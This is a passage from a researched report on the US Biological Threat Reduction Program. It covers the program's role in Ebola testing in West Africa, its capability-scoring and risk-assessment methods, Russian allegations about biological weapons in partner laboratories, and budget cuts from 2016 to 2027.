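A 2016 Associated Press investigation, which CBS News published as *Investigation*, found serious problems at the laboratory. In mid-July 2014, Gary Kobinger of Canada's public health agency rechecked eight of the laboratory's tests. He found discrepancies in four and identified up to five people whom the laboratory had wrongly diagnosed with Ebola. Such mistakes could put a healthy person in a ward full of Ebola patients or send an infected person home. Eric Bertherat, a WHO outbreak expert, wrote of "total confusion" and untracked samples.

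Austin Demby, a US health official who went to evaluate the laboratory, found that Metabiota's and Tulane's initial results disagreed up to 30 percent of the time. He considered Metabiota's more accurate. Tulane soon stopped testing, and the laboratory's results improved. The CDC took over on August 22.

Metabiota's founder, Nathan Wolfe, said there was no evidence that his company had caused the errors and that any error rate was within the range seen elsewhere. He also said that Metabiota did not specialize in outbreak response and had stepped in when most of the world was ignoring the problem. One WHO specialist who had privately criticized the company's optimistic forecasts later wrote that the presence of Metabiota and Tulane had made it much easier to trace contacts.

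The investigation did not mention BTRP, so it does not establish how far the program was responsible. But BTRP had paid for laboratory work at Kenema through Metabiota, and one of the program's main purposes was the safe handling of dangerous samples. In July a WHO official told the agency's chief that the two groups' laboratories "do not meet international standards for Biosecurity".

### The transfer to Liberia

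*The laboratory health system and its response to the Ebola virus disease* (Kennedy, Wasunna and colleagues, 2016) reports that Liberia could not test for Ebola, Lassa or any other hemorrhagic fever when the epidemic began. The National Academies count the transfer of the Kenema technology to Liberia among BTRP's main contributions. USAMRIID's account from the time gives its own staff the leading role. Randal Schoepp, the first author of the study of undiagnosed fevers, traveled to Liberia with his colleague Wes Carter and helped set up a testing laboratory and train local staff. By July 14, 2014, USAMRIID had also supplied more than 10,000 Ebola tests for laboratories in Liberia and Sierra Leone.

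It is unclear when the Liberian laboratory started work. USAMRIID's account suggests it was before mid-July, but *Enhancing laboratory capacity during Ebola virus disease (EVD) heightened surveillance in Liberia* dates the start of Ebola testing at the national reference laboratory to August 7. The later date may refer to regular service in a renovated building.

By 2016 Liberia had at least 21 people trained in Ebola diagnosis. But its health ministry had come to prefer GeneXpert, an automated system that processes a sample in a sealed cartridge and gives a result within 90 minutes. Kennedy and colleagues say the ministry found it easier to use and sustain than conventional RT-PCR.

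### BTRP's mobile laboratories

BTRP's clearest contribution came later, when it hired MRIGlobal, a nonprofit research organization, to build and run two mobile laboratories. Presser, Coffin and colleagues, most of whom worked for MRIGlobal, describe the project in *The deployment of mobile diagnostic laboratories for Ebola virus disease diagnostics* (2021). The laboratories were built in shipping containers and flown to West Africa on one of the world's largest cargo planes. The first opened in Moyamba, Sierra Leone, on January 12, 2015, and the second in Conakry, Guinea, on May 4.

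The two laboratories tested 18,624 samples without a safety incident. They cut the wait for results from more than 24 hours to less than four hours. At Moyamba, staff tested every sample for two Ebola genes and a human gene, according to *Clinical Features of and Risk Factors for Fatal Ebola Virus Disease*. If they did not detect the human gene, the test had failed and a negative Ebola result was invalid.

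But the laboratories arrived late. Sierra Leone's epidemic had peaked in November 2014, and the CDC had tested Moyamba's samples in the town of Bo until January 2015. The containers ran on American voltage, which made equipment hard to replace. Heat, humidity and rain also damaged the containers. Presser and colleagues admit that other organizations ran much cheaper laboratories that were at least as efficient and safe.

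The United States gave the Conakry laboratory to Guinea's health ministry in September 2016 and the other to Sierra Leone's in March 2017. Both countries later used them to test for Covid-19.

### The rest of the military response

Most US military work in West Africa was not part of BTRP. Operation United Assistance, based in Liberia, involved about 2,800 troops. *U.S. Added Speed, Scale to West Africa Ebola Fight* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that Defense Department personnel built ten Ebola treatment units and a separate hospital for infected health workers. The department also provided seven mobile laboratories, which had tested more than 4,000 samples by late February 2015. BTRP's laboratory at Moyamba may have been one of the seven. A Navy research unit had produced more than 100,000 Ebola tests by October 2014.

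DTRA's work on drugs and vaccines was also separate from BTRP's work with partner countries. The agency's Joint Science and Technology Office handles research on chemical and biological defense. During the epidemic, DTRA helped to fund two experimental vaccines and several possible treatments, including the antibody drug ZMapp. Those products came from years of research on protecting American troops.

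### What early testing achieved

The National Academies wrote in a 2020 study, which BTRP alone sponsored, that the program provided "critical assistance early in the response". The timing supports this. Kenema confirmed its first cases about 11 weeks before WHO declared an international emergency on August 8. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that WHO had delayed the declaration on political and economic grounds. The nearest laboratory with the highest level of containment was in Gabon, about 3,000 kilometers from Freetown, so sending samples there would have delayed the results.

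The laboratory was only part of the reason Sierra Leone also identified its first case faster than Guinea had. Guinea's doctors had no reason to expect Ebola, while health workers on Sierra Leone's border had been training for it since the outbreak in Guinea. The laboratory could test only the samples that clinics sent, and the healer and her relatives died before anyone in Kpondu alerted the authorities.

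One laboratory was also not nearly enough. Presser and colleagues, whose work BTRP funded, write that none of the three worst-hit countries had adequate facilities for diagnosing Ebola. International teams in field laboratories tested most of the samples, according to *Ebola Response Impact on Public Health Programs, West Africa, 2014–2017*.

A correct diagnosis helps to stop an epidemic only if someone can safely isolate the patient and trace the patient's contacts. Health workers at the hospital in Kenema ran out of protective equipment and body bags, and used expired chlorine. Cheng, Satter and Larson (2015) reported in *AP Investigation* that more than 40 of the hospital's health workers died.

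In February 2015 the Pentagon said that CTR planned to expand disease surveillance in West Africa. Liberia's lack of testing was a good reason to do so. Sierra Leone's experience was a weaker reason, because the country could recognize Ebola but did not have enough staff, beds or equipment to contain it.

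## Wider work, measurement and budget cuts, 2016 to 2026

BTRP had nearly 30 partner countries in 2016 and more than 30 in 2023. In late 2025 it had 25, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025).

### Southeast Asia

The program began working with the Philippines in 2016 and has renovated seven regional laboratories there that diagnose animal diseases. The country has more than 7,000 islands, so sick animals are often far from the capital, and a regional laboratory can test samples before they spoil. Animal laboratories also matter for human health, because nearly 70 percent of the new diseases identified since the 1970s can pass between animals and people, according to *Global Health Security Risk Assessment in the Biological Threat Reduction Program* (Kharaishvili, Hudson and colleagues, 2020).

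In fiscal 2025 BTRP finished renovating a laboratory with the second-highest containment level at Thailand's regional reference center for foot-and-mouth disease. The disease rarely infects people, but it spreads so quickly among cattle and pigs that an outbreak can shut down a country's meat exports. The program also equipped a new laboratory for teaching biosafety and biosecurity at Indonesia's Defense University. The university is a military institution, whereas the National Research Council's committee had advised BTRP in 2009 to work through civilian ones where it could.

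Besides work on buildings in the region, DTRA has since 2014 supported a biosecurity dialogue that Johns Hopkins University holds with partners in Singapore. It started with Americans and Singaporeans and later included other Southeast Asian countries. Officials who have met there already know whom to call if an outbreak crosses a border. That could save days, but the benefit is hard to measure.

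### The problem of measuring prevention

US law requires the defense secretary to use "metrics to measure the impact and effectiveness" of CTR. In 2013 CTR was still doing this with a scorecard of what it had built and what it had destroyed, including missiles, submarines and chemical weapons. BTRP's part was a count of the facilities it had built and equipped.

*Global Health Security Capacity and Capability Measurement Framework* (Kharaishvili, Blake and colleagues, 2021) explains why BTRP needed a different way to measure its results. Destroyed missiles are easy to count, but an outbreak that a laboratory prevented leaves nothing to count, and nobody can be sure that it would have happened. Counting laboratories is possible, but the total does not show whether the staff can use them.

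In 2012 a National Academy of Sciences review recommended that BTRP measure what new capabilities a country had after working with the program. Two years later the RAND Corporation, a research organization, suggested 73 measures. BTRP's specialists dropped those that were impractical.

One measure they kept was whether a country's epidemiologists had documented an outbreak investigation or shown in an exercise that they could conduct one. They rejected another measure, the share of suspected outbreaks in the past year that the country had investigated. They said the data would be hard to collect and the measure might penalize countries with few outbreaks. Those are fair objections, but the rejected measure was closer to real performance. A country could satisfy the measure they kept with a single good report, even if nobody had investigated its other outbreaks.

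### The risk assessment

To measure a country's progress, BTRP needs to know where the country started. It had assessed this with various methods whose results were hard to compare, so in 2014 it developed a single questionnaire of nearly 1,000 questions and subquestions. They cover, for example, whether pathogen collections exist outside the national laboratories, who may have access to them, how staff pack samples for transport, and whether terrorist groups are active in the region.

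The assessors separate problems that BTRP can address, such as old equipment or missing regulations, from those it cannot, such as power cuts, vaccine shortages or trained staff moving abroad. They record both because a laboratory without reliable electricity may be unable to keep its new freezers cold.

The work has three phases:

1. For up to four weeks, specialists read published research, program files and official websites. They have collected about 250 documents per country on average.
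2. For about four more weeks, they interview people by telephone to check what they have read and fill in the gaps. This has meant 20 to 40 interviews per country.
3. They then visit the country for up to two weeks. Teams have seen between 17 and 30 sites and interviewed up to 150 people.

A full assessment, including the final report, takes 8 to 12 specialists between 10 and 14 weeks. By 2020 BTRP had used the method in more than 25 countries, although in some it stopped before the visit. Skipping the visit saves money, but regulations and official websites describe what laboratories are supposed to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

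Kharaishvili and colleagues report some findings from an assessment of one country, which they do not name. Many pathogen collections contained unlabeled samples. Staff tracked samples in paper logbooks and used wax seals to monitor access. In some laboratories the alarms and cameras were broken or not in use. Nobody checked the backgrounds of people who worked with dangerous pathogens, and the government did not know what many of its laboratories held. The assessors recommended an electronic inventory, background checks, better security at selected sites and a way to pay for its upkeep.

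These findings are useful, but they are more a list of weaknesses than an estimate of risk. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to exploit a weakness and how much harm would follow. The questionnaire covers crime and terrorism, but Kharaishvili and colleagues don't describe a method for turning the answers into a probability.

### The capability framework

The assessment provides the baseline for the capability framework, a scoring system that BTRP launched in 2016 and has used for annual reviews since 2017. The framework has two halves, one for disease surveillance and one for biosafety and biosecurity, and BTRP scores human and animal health separately in each. The halves divide into seven "lines of effort", such as laboratory diagnostics. These divide further into 24 metrics and 170 indicators specific enough to check, such as whether a laboratory has an up-to-date inventory of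 its pathogens.

Scores run from 1 to 5. A country at level 1 has only the basics, and at level 2 it has all the main equipment, procedures and training materials. It reaches level 3 when its staff consistently show that they can use them. At level 4 the country can sustain the work, and at level 5 it helps its neighbors. The old scorecard could not capture the move from 2 to 3, because a country can own a diagnostic machine that nobody knows how to operate.

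BTRP gives each country four scores on every item but does not publish them, so the example below uses an invented country. The example covers the line of effort "consolidating and securing pathogens", and its descriptions follow the framework's definitions.

| Score | What it means | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Conditions before BTRP arrived | 1: no reliable record of which collections exist |
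| Current | Conditions at the latest review | 2: collections documented; government willing to merge them but has not begun |
| Threshold | Realistic target with the current plan and budget | 3: accurate inventories and some progress on merging |
| Objective | What the country could achieve in five years without financial, legal or political limits | 4: collections merged to an acceptable minimum and their risks monitored |

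The country has therefore gained one point and is one point short of its realistic target. BTRP then combines this score with those for the other two lines of effort in biosafety and biosecurity, which cover national regulations and laboratory practice. If the country scores 4 for regulations and 3 for practice, the simple average of 2, 4 and 3 is 3, or "demonstrated capability", even though the government has not merged any collections. Kharaishvili and colleagues do not give BTRP's formula, which may weight the scores differently. But any average can hide a weakness that would be enough on its own to allow a theft.

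The framework measures capacity and capability, not threat. If the invented country's score rises from 1 to 3, it will know what pathogens it has and look after them better, so theft will probably become less likely. The score does not show how much less likely, or whether anyone was planning a theft. Scores for disease surveillance are even less closely related to threat. The framework leaves out medical treatment, which is outside BTRP's mission, so a country could score well on detection and still fail to contain an outbreak, as Sierra Leone did in 2014.

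The framework is still a clear improvement on the scorecard, because a capability score can fall if trained staff leave or a new government loses interest, while a count of laboratories built can only rise. Kharaishvili and colleagues, one of whom was a BTRP division chief, report that most partner countries are making the expected progress, but outsiders cannot check this without the scores. Third parties carry out some of the reviews in the partner country, while others are internal desk exercises. The framework also does not yet consistently measure effects across a region or the value of professional relationships, which are the main purpose of efforts like the Southeast Asian dialogue.

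### The 2020 recommendations

The National Academies' 2020 study of BTRP set out a vision for the next five years. It urged the program to:

- treat natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks as parts of one problem;
- identify where needs and opportunities are greatest;
- select its partners accordingly, both abroad and within the United States;
- build stronger networks inside the Pentagon; and
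- keep evaluating its progress and adjusting its methods.

The reasoning was that advances in biology, easier access to information and faster travel and trade were producing new threats, and that distance protected the United States less than before. BTRP planned to use the capability framework to decide how to carry out the recommendations.

The framework shows where a country is weak, but not which country poses the greatest danger. A country with low scores and few pathogens may pose less danger than one with average scores, a large anthrax collection and an active terrorist group. The scores therefore cannot replace the threat assessments that Senator Hagan asked for in 2012.

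### Russian accusations

Russian officials have long claimed that laboratories supported by BTRP are a cover for biological weapons work. The central reference laboratory in Georgia was an early target of these claims. In 2018 the Georgian government invited foreign experts to inspect it, and they reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful work.

The accusations intensified sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia said the United States had been running a biological weapons program in Ukrainian laboratories, which the US and Ukrainian governments denied. The Pentagon said it had supported 46 peaceful Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites over two decades. In March, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons program in Ukraine.

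Russia then used the procedures of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, but a special meeting of the treaty's members ended without agreement. In November Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, including Kenya, a BTRP partner.

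The dispute spread to Africa in May 2022, when monkeypox was spreading in Europe and North America. Igor Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's chemical and biological defenses, pointed out that the strain came from Nigeria, where he said Washington controlled at least four biological laboratories. The US government denied it. Nigeria had been reporting monkeypox cases since 2017, so a laboratory was not needed to explain the virus's origin. Kirillov continued to accuse the Pentagon of military biological work in Africa until his death in 2024.

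Russia has shown that the Pentagon pays for laboratories that store dangerous pathogens and study local diseases. The program has never hidden this, and the Biological Weapons Convention permits such work for peaceful and protective purposes. Russia has not produced public evidence that any of the laboratories developed a weapon.

The accusations are hard to disprove, however, because the treaty has no inspectors and much of BTRP's information is confidential. BTRP shares its risk assessments with the partner country and US agencies, but gives them to other countries only with the partner's permission. This keeps security gaps secret, but it also leaves a Kenyan or Nigerian journalist who wants to check the Russian story with little evidence besides official denials. Visits like the one in Georgia probably answer the accusations better than denials do.

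### The budget

The table shows BTRP's budget separately from that of CTR as a whole, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | BTRP | All of CTR | BTRP's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, requested | | | nearly 60% |
| 2021, enacted | 225 | 360 | 63% |
| 2022, requested | 124 | 240 | 52% |
| 2026, enacted | no separate figure in the budget book | 282.8 | |
| 2027, requested | no separate figure in the budget book | 221.3 | |

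Administrations of both parties have tried to cut the program, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. For fiscal 2021, the first Trump administration proposed reducing BTRP by 38 percent. Congress refused and gave CTR as a whole about $120 million more than the administration had requested. The Biden administration then proposed cutting BTRP for fiscal 2022 to 45 percent below what Congress had provided the year before, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*.

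The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) gives the figures for 2026 and 2027. (The Trump administration renamed the Defense Department in 2025.) The 2027 request for CTR is about 22 percent below the 2026 level. If BTRP still gets between 52 and 63 percent of CTR's funding, it would receive roughly $115 million to $140 million, but a change in CTR's priorities could easily put it outside that range.

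President Trump signed the law funding CTR for fiscal 2026 on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year, and the Office of Management and Budget (2026) released the money to CTR as a lump sum. CTR can commit it until the end of fiscal 2028, so a smaller budget in 2027 may not affect laboratories for a year or two.

Congress resisted a cut in 2020, but this time both armed services committees have accepted the administration's figure. The House committee voted 44 to 12 for a fiscal 2027 defense bill with $221 million for CTR, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 for a bill with the same amount, according to the center's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). These bills only authorize spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law.

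The budget book also shows funding for Africa Command falling 42 percent, from $320.9 million to $186.7 million. That total covers all security cooperation in the region, including military training and equipment, so BTRP's African budget may not be falling by the same proportion. The cut does show the administration's priorities, since funding for the Indo-Pacific region rises from $1.89 billion to $2.04 billion. The Department of War says its aims are to defend the homeland, deter China and have allies carry more of the burden. A biological program that followed the same priorities would protect its work in the Philippines before its work in Uganda.

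### The foreign assistance review

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a review of all foreign aid programs. A Pentagon working paper then examined the effects of agencies cutting their staff by 25, 50 or 75 percent, or of the Pentagon abolishing them. The possible consequences included an end to funding for pandemic surveillance, according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes*. The paper is not evidence that the Pentagon adopted any of these options.

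In its financial report, published that November, DTRA says it is shaping CTR to fit the review and an "increased focus on ally and partner burden sharing". The agency's net costs fell by $95.1 million, or 4.8 percent, in fiscal 2025. It attributes part of the drop to fewer grants and "a refocus of certain Cooperative Threat Reduction programs", but does not specify which programs or how much each lost.

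The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also does not name any country or biological project it has dropped. The fall from more than 30 partners in 2023 to 25 suggests that some partnerships have ended, although the two counts may define a partner differently. Some work continued, including the projects in Thailand and Indonesia.

BTRP already expected partners to take over running costs eventually, but they may now have to do so sooner. A middle-income country such as Thailand can probably maintain a renovated laboratory, but poorer partners may find this harder. The broken alarms and unused cameras in the 2020 risk assessment show what can happen when there is no money or staff to maintain security equipment.

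The closing of CDC offices in Africa makes an early handover riskier. Creedon had hoped that the CDC would help sustain CTR's laboratories. Where the CDC has left, a health ministry that loses BTRP's support may also have no American agency nearby to help train new staff or fix a faulty test.
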